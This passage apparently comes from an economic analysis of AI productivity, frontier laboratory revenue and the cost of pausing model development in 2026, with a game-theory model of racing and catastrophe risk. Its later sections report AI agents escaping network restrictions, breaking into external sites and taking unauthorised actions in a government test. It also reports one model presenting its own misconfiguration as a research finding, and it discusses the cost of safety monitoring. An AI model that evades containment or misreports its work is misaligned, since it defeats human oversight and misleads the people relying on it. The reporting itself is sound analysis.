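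The average number of pull requests per developer slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, the tenth month after the announcement. The announcement itself had little effect. The study compared each developer's output with their own earlier output and with that of colleagues whose use of AI had not changed in the same month. Output rose by about 12% when developers started using AI, and the gain grew to 46% at the level of use they had reached by April 2026. On a logarithmic scale, this accounts for about half of the total increase. The other half reached all developers at the same time, so the study could not determine whether it came from better models, automated review, pressure from management or something else.

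The additional work seems to have been real. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, when it would probably have shrunk if developers had split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

Output roughly tripled among the quarter of developers who used AI most, rose by 5% to 26% among average users, and did not rise among light users. Heavy use may be a result of high productivity as well as a cause, so light users would not necessarily have tripled their output by using AI more. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but in older ones it was only 12%, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A firm with a lot of old code could therefore gain much less from the same tools.

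Reviewers struggled to keep up. The number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company made up much of the difference with automated tools, which reviewed 19% of pull requests before the change and 84% afterwards. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. The share of pull requests that developers had to reverse did not rise, but this rate does not measure slower damage, such as code that becomes difficult to maintain.

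Price was not much of an obstacle. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while output rose about 1.7-fold. If AI produced all of the increase, each additional pull request cost about $45 in fees, much less than an engineer's pay for the hours it would normally take. The real cost is higher because this excludes the other coding tool and the reviewers' time.

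He and colleagues regard their result as an upper bound for the industry, because the company was unusually enthusiastic and had many new repositories. They also measured pull requests, and a company can merge twice as many without earning more from its product.

### From code written to software used

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured the effect at stages closer to the customer. They combined public records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub with Microsoft's data on the use of AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, because by 2025 many apparent non-users were probably using AI in private. When they applied the same method to two coding tools without AI, they found very small effects, which suggests that the results are not just due to developers adopting new tools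 when they are about to be busy.

Tools that complete a line of code as the developer types raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. The increase was smaller at stages of development further from writing code.

| Stage of software production | Output with all three kinds of tool, compared with none |
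|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

On a logarithmic scale, the gain in releases of new versions was about a quarter as large as the gain in commits. Demirer and colleagues then examined four large software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, most sharply in Apple's store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months had not grown in any of the four marketplaces, and a larger share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The additional apps may be poor, or customers may need more time to discover them.

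To calculate a percentage change in releases, the study had to leave out most developers, because they had released nothing in the 11 weeks before adoption. If AI helped some of them start releasing software, the 30% figure is too low. The study also leaves out software that companies write for internal use, where finding an audience is less of a problem.

The researchers explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with further effort, such as review. Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by A, and the effective effort at the next stage grows by a factor of B. Output at the next stage then grows by a factor of

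[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)B^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ measures how much the next stage depends on the output it receives rather than on its own effort, and σ measures how easily one can replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25 (ρ = −3), so more code is a poor replacement for more review.

If θ is one half, for illustration, and reviewers' capacity stays the same, doubling the amount of code raises output at the next stage by only 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by 26%. But if code and review capacity both double, output doubles.

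The value of the next model therefore depends heavily on what it improves. In this example, if AI has already doubled the amount of code, a model that only writes more code can raise output by at most 4%, and a pause that delayed it would cost almost nothing. A model whose code needed half as much review would raise output by 65%. A firm could get some of this benefit without a new model by hiring reviewers or using existing AI to review code, as the company in He and colleagues' study did. The review bottleneck can thus result from either slow firms or inadequate models.

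### Slow firms or inadequate models?

One way to separate the two explanations is to test AI where slow adoption is not a serious obstacle. Epoch AI, which researches AI, did this with tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

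The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so they are unreliable reviewers, which makes checking harder to automate.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes such failures in an earlier round of the test, in which the best models averaged 65%. GPT-6 Astra, running a small experiment on other models, set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as an important finding about those models. A person at Epoch AI would have had to reject or revise every piece of work in the test. Fable 5.1 was good enough most of the time at a simpler task, making a basic chart, so Epoch AI removed that task from the test and now partly automates it. At least in this small and interested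 organisation, adoption followed soon after the model was good enough.

A model can save time even when its work falls short of an employee's standard. Suppose a task takes a person ten hours, checking the model's attempt takes two, and fixing it takes time in proportion to what is missing. An attempt that is 65% complete then saves 4.5 hours, and one that is 82% complete saves 6.2. These estimates are probably too high, since Hong and colleagues suspect that the models do best on the easier parts. If a model met the full standard so reliably that nobody had to check its work, it would save all ten hours. So most firms could justify using current models far more than they do, and better models could still save a lot more time.

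Epoch AI's work is also harder and more open-ended than much office work. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges the newest model to be "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but with important gaps within many tasks. He adds that even a model without those gaps would not cover most jobs, because using a computer is only one part of them.

Evidence on individual workers supports the opposite explanation. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed a representative sample of Americans about their jobs and tasks in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*. People in many occupations used generative AI, but in most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers did. Workers with very similar jobs could mostly have used the same models, so the models' general quality cannot explain why only some did. Employers may ban the tools, some workers may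 lack the skills or interest, and tasks with the same name may differ in ways that matter. A better model might help with the last of these, but it would not directly change the others.

If inadequate models were holding back use, use should jump when a better model comes out. There are some signs of this in programming. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of developers starting to use Claude Code each week climbed sharply around the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and that the productivity effects of AI tools followed the timing of major model releases. At the company that wanted to double its output, the share of pull requests written with AI rose fastest after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 and eventually reached about 90%.

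However, companies usually release new models alongside product changes. Anthropic made Claude Code, previously only a preview, generally available on the day it released Opus 4. Adoption of OpenAI's Codex jumped in June 2025, when OpenAI gave the agent internet access, and then stayed roughly level through the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The St. Louis Fed also notes a jump in business adoption after the launch of ChatGPT, which put a convenient interface on a refined version of a model that developers could already use. Product changes can therefore increase adoption about as visibly as new models do.

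For most tasks, a better model may no longer make much difference. Mowshowitz (2026) finds in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 is no better than the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is not worth its price for many tasks. They expect the economic impact of frontier models to become even more concentrated in fields such as chip design, finance and software. Firms outside these fields would lose little from a pause at first, and the capability they do want would keep getting cheaper.

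No study has measured how much of the delay comes from slow firms and how much from inadequate models. As a rough estimate, slow absorption probably explains at least three quarters of cases where a firm or worker does not use AI at all, since others doing similar work already find the same models useful. The rest would include work that current models do badly and work where the benefit is worth less than the price.

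For firms that use AI regularly but get little additional output from it, the two explanations may be about equally important. At the company He and colleagues studied, about half of the increase came from individual developers starting to use AI and then using it more. The other half reached everyone at once, and better models could account for anywhere from none to all of it. The models' share would be larger if they also led developers to use AI more. Similarly, either reorganising the company or producing more reliable code could ease the bottleneck in review.

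When a firm wants AI to do a whole task without supervision, most of the delay probably comes from models not being good enough, perhaps nine tenths of it in unregulated work like Epoch AI's. In medicine or law the share would be lower, because even with a good enough model, firms would still have to wait for approval and for rules on who is liable for its mistakes.

Most firms still make little or no use of AI, so if every firm counts equally, slow absorption might account for about two thirds of the delay and inadequate models for the other third. If firms were weighted by spending, the share due to models would be larger, because the heaviest users have already dealt with many of the organisational obstacles. That share would also grow during a pause, as more firms finished reorganising and found that the model was the remaining obstacle.

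## What a laboratory earns from having the newest model

Frontier laboratories earn most of their money from a small minority of customers. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports in its profile *Anthropic* that more than 11,900 customers spending at least $100,000 each accounted for 74% of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026. About 40 million smaller customers made up the rest. A laboratory that delayed its next model could therefore lose sales even if most firms had no use for the model yet. If its rivals kept to their schedules, the size of the loss would depend first on how closely revenue follows releases.

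### Revenue and release dates

Anthropic's listing documents give the fullest record. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports the second and third quarters of 2026 from the amended filing. Sacra gives the first quarter and the totals for 2025, so the last quarter of 2025 can be calculated by subtraction.

| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Change on the previous quarter | A major release in the quarter |
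|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth, 2025 | $2.0 billion | +48% | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November |
| First, 2026 | $4.7 billion | +132% | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February |
| Second, 2026 | $11.6 billion | +144% | Fable 5, 9 June |
| Third, 2026 | $17.0 billion | +47% | Fable 5.1, 1 September |

Anthropic's revenue grew fastest in the second quarter, when ordinary customers had access to a Mythos-class model for only three days. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts the company's run rate (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) at $30 billion in April and above $47 billion by the late-May funding round. All of that revenue came from less capable models. Much of the growth came from existing customers. Rijo reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much.

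Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, but growth slowed, which Mowshowitz connects with a period when its models were weaker in practice relative to its rivals'. Users disliked several Opus models, Fable raised concerns about data retention, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. If revenue had grown by 144%, as it did in the second quarter, it would have been $11.2 billion higher. If it had grown by the same dollar amount as in that quarter, it would have been only $1.4 billion higher. Growth of 144% a quarter cannot last long, so the shortfall was probably closer to the lower figure, and weaker models would explain only part of it.

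OpenAI's revenue did not clearly jump at a release either. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) puts its 2025 revenue at about $13.1 billion. Monthly revenue first passed $1 billion in July, just before GPT-5 came out, and reached about $1.7 billion by the end of the year, a rise of up to 70% in five months. At OpenAI's usual pace of tripling every year, it would have risen by 58% in that time, so GPT-5 hardly changed the trend.

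The public evidence on OpenAI is thinner for 2026. Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, put the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $100 billion in July. Sacra estimates Anthropic's run rate that month at $65 billion, which would leave about $35 billion for OpenAI. Fortune (2026) mentions a report that OpenAI had missed some internal targets for revenue and users, though OpenAI's finance chief spoke of a "vertical wall of demand".

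New models may still be important to revenue. Customers may take months to build a new model into their work, so a release in one quarter can raise sales in the next two. Quarterly totals also cannot show how many customers would have left without a new model.

### How readily customers leave

*Demand for LLMs* (2025) used records from OpenRouter, where developers can easily switch between models, to follow three releases. It found that use of each new model jumped at once and levelled off within a few weeks. A new version of Claude Sonnet drew users mainly from older versions, while the release of Gemini 2.5 had no obvious effect on demand for other models. Gemini 2.5 was free at the time, so its release is weak evidence of how paying customers behave.

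When a new model mostly takes over sales from the same laboratory's old one, as in the Claude case, the laboratory would keep most of those sales during a delay, at least until a rival released something better.

Some users do not switch to newer models. *State of AI* (2026), which analysed 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, describes a "glass slipper" effect in which users who find early on that a model suits their task tend to stay with it. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found old and new versions of open models in use side by side. This may be because a firm that has tested a version on its own task, tuned its instructions and controlled its costs does not want to disturb a stable product. The data come from a single period, so they cannot show how long old versions stay in use.

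Contracts do little to protect a laboratory's revenue. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, many of which can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who commit to a minimum spend over several years. At the end of September it had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, which is less than eleven weeks of sales at the third quarter's rate.

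Sacra reports that companies often use both Anthropic and OpenAI and shift work between them as each release changes which model is best at a task. A laboratory whose next model is late would therefore lose some work soon after a rival's release, and could win some of it back when it releases its own. Customers also leave for reasons other than model quality. The legal software company Spellbook moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

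### What the newest model can charge, and for how long

Anthropic charges $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1, $20 for Opus 5.5 and $10 for Sonnet 5.5, according to Sacra. Customers therefore pay two and a half times as much per token for the most capable model as for the next one down. But new versions can also bring price cuts. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the filing's estimate that price cuts introduced with new versions, together with contractual discounts, reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%. A laboratory that released no new versions would avoid the price cuts that come with them, until competition forced it to lower prices anyway.

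Much of that competition comes from open models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* cites a study of OpenRouter between May and September 2025, when open models reached about 90% of the performance of closed models, which only their owners can run or license. Closed models still handled about 80% of all tokens, at around six times the price, though the average prices given ($1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones) differ by a factor of eight. Customers were evidently willing to pay much more for the last tenth of performance, for reliability, or to avoid the trouble of switching.

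By July 2026, closed models from the four leading American laboratories handled 23% of OpenRouter's tokens. This figure covers fewer companies than the earlier one, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the fall is very large. The laboratories' sales did not collapse, because total use of the marketplace had grown so much that their 23% was about 25 times the marketplace's entire volume in January 2025. Their share of spending is also larger than their share of tokens. It would be 64% if all the other traffic went to models at a sixth of the price.

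The time an open model takes to match a closed one depends on the test and on the model's size. Epoch AI's estimate of less than a year applies to models that fit on a personal computer. Larger open models, which customers rent on somebody else's servers, should trail by less. Sacra names Kimi K3, a very large open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, among the competitors for developers' work. The coding company Cursor has built its own model on an earlier version of Kimi, so some of the laboratories' customers can already replace part of what they buy. A reasonable working assumption is that a laboratory has six months before cheap imitation hurts its business, although imitators probably take longer to match it on long, difficult tasks.

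Rivals with closed models can catch up faster. Sevilla and colleagues count GPT-5 as OpenAI's leading model from 7 August 2025 until GPT-5.2 replaced it on 11 December, and judge that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. Fable 5 was Anthropic's newest model of its class for twelve weeks. A model can still earn money after it loses first place, but at a lower price or from fewer customers.

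### The accounts of one generation

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both argued that each model pays for itself, and that their companies lose money only because they are already paying for the next, more expensive one. Whether this is true depends on four quantities: the cost of developing the model, its monthly revenue, its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers), and the number of months it sells. The model pays for itself after

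development cost ÷ (monthly revenue × gross margin)

months, provided that revenue and margin hold steady.

Sevilla and colleagues estimated what GPT-5 earned and what it cost to develop. Because OpenAI's accounts cannot be divided by model, they counted all of the company's sales during GPT-5's four months in the lead. Revenue was about $6 billion and inference cost about $4 billion, which leaves a gross profit of $2 billion, or $0.5 billion a month. They conservatively counted development costs only from April 2025, after the release of the earlier model o3, which gives four months of research costing about $5 billion. On these figures, GPT-5 would have needed ten months, rather than four, to recover that cost.

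Other reasonable accounting choices make the result worse. Staff, marketing and administration used up almost all of the gross profit. OpenAI also reportedly passed about 20% of its revenue to Microsoft. If we subtract that share, OpenAI kept only about $0.2 billion a month and would have needed 25 months to recover the cost of GPT-5's research. But that research also contributed to later models, so charging all of it to GPT-5 overstates the model's cost. Sevilla and colleagues add that even an unprofitable model can attract customers and help a laboratory raise money for a better one.

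Kahn reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and a cost of revenue of $2.4 billion, a gross margin of 85%. He describes another $9.7 billion as computing costs for research and development, but the company's entire compute bill for those months was about $8.9 billion, so the figure is probably the whole research budget, including staff. Gross profit was about $2.3 billion a month, so Anthropic earned back six months of research spending in a little over four months.

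The two margins may not be fully comparable, because Sevilla and colleagues include the cost of serving OpenAI's many free users, while Kahn describes Anthropic's figure as the cost of serving customers. Even so, OpenAI's accounts for late 2025 are a poor guide to what every laboratory now earns from a new model.

### A longer interval between generations

The table shows what would happen if a laboratory with GPT-5's estimated finances sold one model for a year instead of four months. It assumes that revenue stays at $1.5 billion a month and serving costs at $1 billion, and that imitators start to hurt the business in the seventh month. The 10% rates are illustrative.

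| What happens | Gross profit | Development cost | Result | Result per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four months on sale | $2.0 billion | $5 billion | −$3.0 billion | −$0.75 billion |
| Twelve months, sales hold steady | $6.0 billion | $5 billion | +$1.0 billion | +$0.08 billion |
| Twelve months, 10% of customers leave each month from the seventh | $5.1 billion | $5 billion | +$0.1 billion | +$0.01 billion |
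| Twelve months, price falls 10% each month from the seventh | $3.3 billion | $5 billion | −$1.7 billion | −$0.14 billion |
| Twelve months, sales hold steady, research spending continues as before | $6.0 billion | $15 billion | −$9.0 billion | −$0.75 billion |

Price cuts do much more harm here than departures. When a customer leaves, the laboratory loses revenue but saves the cost of serving them, whereas a price cut reduces revenue and leaves the cost unchanged. With a gross margin of a third, a price cut of a third eliminates the profit. A laboratory with Anthropic's margin could survive much deeper cuts, and if serving costs fell as fast as prices, the fourth case would become the third.

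If a rival overtook the model as quickly as Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook GPT-5, and 10% of customers therefore left each month from the fourth month onwards, the model would not pay for itself until its eighteenth month.

The last row shows that a longer interval saves money only if the laboratory spends less. A laboratory that stopped its largest training runs but kept all its researchers and experimental chips busy would still have most of its old costs, with fewer new products. It could recover some of those costs by using some of the chips to serve customers.

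On these figures, the longer interval looks better in every case where research spending falls. Laboratories still release models often because they expect each one to increase sales. Suppose a laboratory releases three models in the year, each costing $5 billion to develop, and each release after the first multiplies monthly gross profit by x. The fast schedule then earns $2 billion × (1 + x + x²) before development costs. After those costs, it earns more within the year than a single model with steady sales only if x exceeds 2.2, or 1.9 if the single model's price falls.

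Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in each of the first two quarters of 2026, so growth on that scale has happened, though new models caused only some of it. OpenAI's revenue has tripled every year, a factor of 1.44 every four months. With x at 1.5, the laboratory on the fast schedule ends the year $6.5 billion behind the one with steady sales, but by then it earns $0.6 billion a month more. If it could then stop spending and keep that monthly lead, it would recover the difference in about ten more months. Both are hard when rivals release a model every few months.

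A delay by one laboratory alone can therefore raise its profit for a few quarters and still be bad for its owners, because it gives up growth. How bad depends on how much of x comes from the new model and how much comes from customers who would have expanded their use anyway. The second quarter of 2026 suggests that the amount from those customers can be very large.

### When demand exceeds capacity

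A laboratory that cannot serve all its customers loses less at first from delaying the next model. Suppose its chips can handle 100 units of work a month and customers want 130. If a rival's new model draws away a fifth of that demand, the laboratory still has requests for 104 units and sells all 100. Its sales fall only if it loses more than 23% of demand. It still loses the chance to raise prices, and some customers who leave will be slow to return when it has more chips.

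Compute shortages were common in 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record capital spending was not buying enough compute to meet demand. According to Bogaart and colleagues, Emberson and Sevilla estimated that the number of tokens the world could serve was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. A laboratory that falls behind has further protection if its rivals are also short of chips, because they cannot easily take on its customers.

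The shortage can also make a better model more valuable, because the laboratory wants to earn as much as possible from each hour of chip time. At Anthropic's prices, a token from Fable 5.1 brings in 2.5 times as much as one from Opus 5.5. If Fable needed twice as much chip time per token, Anthropic would earn 25% more per hour by running Fable, but if it needed three times as much, Anthropic would earn 17% less. Anthropic does not publish how much chip time each model needs. If a new model raised earnings per hour of chip time by 25% across the whole business, a three-month delay at the third quarter's scale would cost about $4.2 billion in revenue, even if every chip stayed busy.

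Anthropic's accounts offer some support for this. For every dollar it spent on serving customers, it took in about $1.10 in the first half of 2025 and $6.80 in the first half of 2026. Part of that sixfold rise probably came from better models that customers would pay more for. Much of the rest could have come from cheaper inference, fuller use of the chips and a larger share of paying customers, all of which Anthropic could have pursued with the models it had.

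More recent growth has been much less profitable. Rijo reports that $5 billion of Anthropic's third-quarter compute came under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts total compute costs at $5.6 billion for the second quarter, and Sacra puts them at $9.9 billion for the third. Compute costs rose by $4.3 billion, while revenue rose by $5.4 billion. Some of the additional compute went into research, so the margin on the new sales was higher than these totals imply. But when a laboratory has to rent expensive chips at short notice to serve new customers, a delay that keeps those customers away reduces its profit by much less than its revenue.

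## Slowing alone and slowing together

Suppose three equally good laboratories each plan to release a new model in June. If one postpones until September, some of its customers will switch to its rivals' newer models over the summer. If all three postpone, customers have no newer model to switch to, and each laboratory keeps roughly the sales it had. A joint delay therefore costs each laboratory much less than delaying alone, even though users wait longer for a better model.

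Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to a game in which each player does better by racing whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had all held back. Whether this describes AI depends on how much a lab earns by arriving early and how much danger speed adds. Gan (2026) models both together in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

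### Three laboratories and one prize

In Gan's model, three laboratories compete to finish the takeoff period, which again ends when AI outperforms top experts. Each chooses a fixed share of its compute for capability research, gives 5% to safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. Halving the capability research share from 50% to 25% delays a laboratory's finish only from 18 months to 22, because its stock of chips keeps growing.

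Every laboratory that finishes owns a business worth B. One of them also wins a prize worth Π, which represents commercial leadership. If laboratory n finishes in month Tₙ, its chance of winning is

pₙ = e^(−κTₙ) / (the sum of e^(−κT) over all the laboratories).

Here κ measures how much an early finish helps. Gan sets it at 0.075 a month, so a head start of one year multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. A laboratory a year ahead of two level rivals then has a 55% chance of winning, compared with a third if all three are level.

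Speed also adds danger. A catastrophe at any one laboratory destroys the value of all three. Slower research means more months of exposure to the models that already exist, but also more safety knowledge before each new step, and with Gan's numbers the second effect is larger. Each laboratory maximises

(chance of no catastrophe) × e^(−rT) × (B + Πp),

where r is a discount rate of 0.25% a month. Gan sets Π at three times B.

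Ignoring the danger, a laboratory that alone finishes one month late loses 2.75% of its expected value. Lower odds of winning the prize account for 2.5 percentage points of that loss, and receiving the money later accounts for the other 0.25. If all three laboratories finish a month late, their odds don't change and each loses only 0.25%, one-eleventh as much.

Delaying alone also reduces the danger less, since each laboratory creates a third of it and can reduce only that third. A joint delay of one month is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly risks) by at least 0.0025. For a laboratory acting alone, a month's delay is worthwhile only if the same delay by all three would lower the hazard by at least 0.083, which is 33 times as much.

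In Gan's model, competing laboratories put half of their compute into capability research, complete the takeoff in 18 months and face a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule that maximises their joint value, they put 0.06% of compute into this research, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the risk falls to 6%. If the rule can delay completion by at most a year, the best research share is 7.7% and the risk is 47%.

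Gan's formula can also give the value of each combination of fast and slow laboratories. In the table, a slow laboratory uses 0.06% of its compute for research. A fast one uses 50%, except in the second row, where the two fast laboratories respond to the slow one by cutting their share to 35%. Values are scaled so that a laboratory is worth 100 when all three are fast.

| What the laboratories do | Value of a slow laboratory | Value of a fast laboratory | Risk of catastrophe |
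|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | – | 100 | 75% |
| One slows, two race | 79 | 212 | 57% |
| Two slow, one races | 113 | 469 | 39% |
| All three slow | 332 | – | 6% |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A laboratory's value is 100 if it races and 79 if it slows when its rivals race, and 469 if it races and 332 if it slows when they slow. Each laboratory therefore races, although all of them would more than triple their value by slowing together. Most of that gain comes from avoiding a catastrophe. If we leave out that danger and count only the delay and the prize, a laboratory that slows this much loses 54% of its value if it slows alone and 12% if its rivals slow too.

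### What the calibration decides

Gan estimates how much of the race is due to competition for the prize by removing only that competition from the model. Research then falls to 0.33% of compute and the risk falls to 12%. Removing the competition lowers the risk by 63 percentage points, which is 91% of the 69-point reduction under the common rule.

However, the contest's share of the reduction depends on the order of the changes. If Gan first makes each laboratory count the full danger that its own research creates, and then removes the contest, the contest accounts for just 39% of the reduction. The average over both orders is 65%. The two forces multiply each other because a laboratory that ignores two thirds of the danger gives every reason for haste three times as much weight relative to the danger. When Gan assumes a 25% risk at full speed instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 69%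 or 20%, depending on the order, and 44% on average.

These percentages depend heavily on assumptions. As in Gan's earlier work, the 18 months and the 75% are the AI Futures Project's judgments. Gan also assumes that competing laboratories give half of their compute to capability research, then sets κ, the strength of the contest, to whatever value makes this their best choice, so κ is in effect an assumption too.

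This procedure infers the commercial value of a head start from the danger that laboratories seem willing to accept. κ has to be large to explain why anyone would race at a 75% risk. At a 25% risk, the same procedure gives a κ of only about 0.01, and a year's head start raises a laboratory's odds by about 12%. A six-week delay by one laboratory would then cost it 0.8% of its value, compared with 3.7% in the main case. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give median risks of 5% to 10%. When the risk is below about 12%, no value of κ produces the assumed race, because discounting and the neglected part of the danger already push the laboratories past it.

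A laboratory that does not believe in the danger would hurry even without a prize. Market evidence would give a better estimate of κ, for example how many customers stay with the first laboratory to offer a new capability. But in this model, delaying alone costs a laboratory more than delaying jointly for any κ above zero.

Gan leaves out what laboratories earn from customers during the takeoff period and what customers gain from better models. The common rule is therefore the best one for the laboratories' final value, but it may be far too slow for society, including people who are waiting for a new medicine and have no say in the rule.

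### Restraint by one laboratory, and shared findings

When one of the laboratories in Gan's model slows to the 0.06% share by itself, the risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction from a common rule. Its rivals also slow down somewhat, because their odds have already improved and another month of speed gains them less. If the assumed prize were smaller relative to B, the rivals would respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

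Gan finds one arrangement that slows the race without any limit on research. If every laboratory immediately publishes all its capability findings, they all work from the same frontier, so none can get ahead and speed no longer improves any laboratory's chance of the prize. Each laboratory's research also advances all of them at once, so they share the danger it adds and the earlier finish it brings in the same proportion. The laboratories then choose the same total amount of research as they would under the common rule.

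The result holds only if laboratories publish everything immediately. A laboratory that waits six months to publish has a six-month head start, which brings back part of the contest. Keeping research private has the same effect. Gan also assumes that contributing has no downside for a laboratory apart from its effect on timing and danger, and leaves out foreign developers, who could read the findings too. Today's open models fall far short of these conditions, because other laboratories usually get a finished model's weights but little of the research behind it. A laboratory that published everything while its rivals kept their secrets would only help them overtake it, so someone would still have to get all the laboratories to share.

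### OpenAI's two pauses

The pauses of 2026 show what laboratories have been willing to give up. OpenAI's first began after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. According to OpenAI's statement of 18 August, the company immediately stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters on work where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then allowed this work to resume piece by piece. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks and postponed the largest run.

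Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as did product work. Many research tasks involving Astra stayed paused beyond the two weeks because they did not yet meet stricter security rules. OpenAI moved safety research to the new systems first. The company wrote that meeting the new standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give the cost in dollars or the delay in weeks.

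OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of the inference it monitors. If the company has no spare chips, it can run 17% less of that inference, which over a year is equivalent to stopping it for nearly nine weeks. The permanent safeguards could therefore take up more research time than the two-week halt, but they also reduce the chance of another incident that would force a longer halt.

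Sam Altman said at the time that new models would still come soon but that the halt would affect later releases, according to 刘 (2026), *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

The September pause was broader and lasted 11 days. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web got around OpenAI's network restrictions during a training run and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI on its decision to stop the affected run and then all other training, evaluation and inference with tools for its most capable models. The pause did not cover less capable models. According to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), OpenAI said that it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it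 expected to have to "hit pause" again.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November, refers to "a real competitive cost". It does not estimate the loss, and OpenAI has an interest in making its restraint look expensive. But the September pause stopped work on the models that mattered most to OpenAI's competitive position, so some cost is very likely.

### Anthropic's delays

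Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks earlier in the year, after two incidents in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test. The company had already begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April. Those engineers might otherwise have been building products on existing models, so moving them could affect customers sooner than the training pause did.

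On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, though no incident had forced it to. The delay is mainly meant to give Anthropic time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. It will last at least six weeks. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Anthropic is still selling its existing models.

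Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so six weeks may now bring as much progress as twelve did then.

How much Anthropic gives up by pausing depends on what it would otherwise have done with the chips. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asks whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent these weeks on post-training anyway. If so, Anthropic loses little from the delay. Another commenter replies that because the statement was so public, employees would have a strong reason to speak up if it were misleading. A training schedule from before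 the decision would settle the matter, but laboratories keep these secret.

Anthropic also accepted a smaller restriction. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research on better ones. Customers do not have to wait. If Anthropic produced such a model every three months, its researchers would be using the previous one about 15% of the time. They would lose about 15% of the improvement in research speed from each new model, which might be small for one model but would accumulate over several.

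### Looking for the damage

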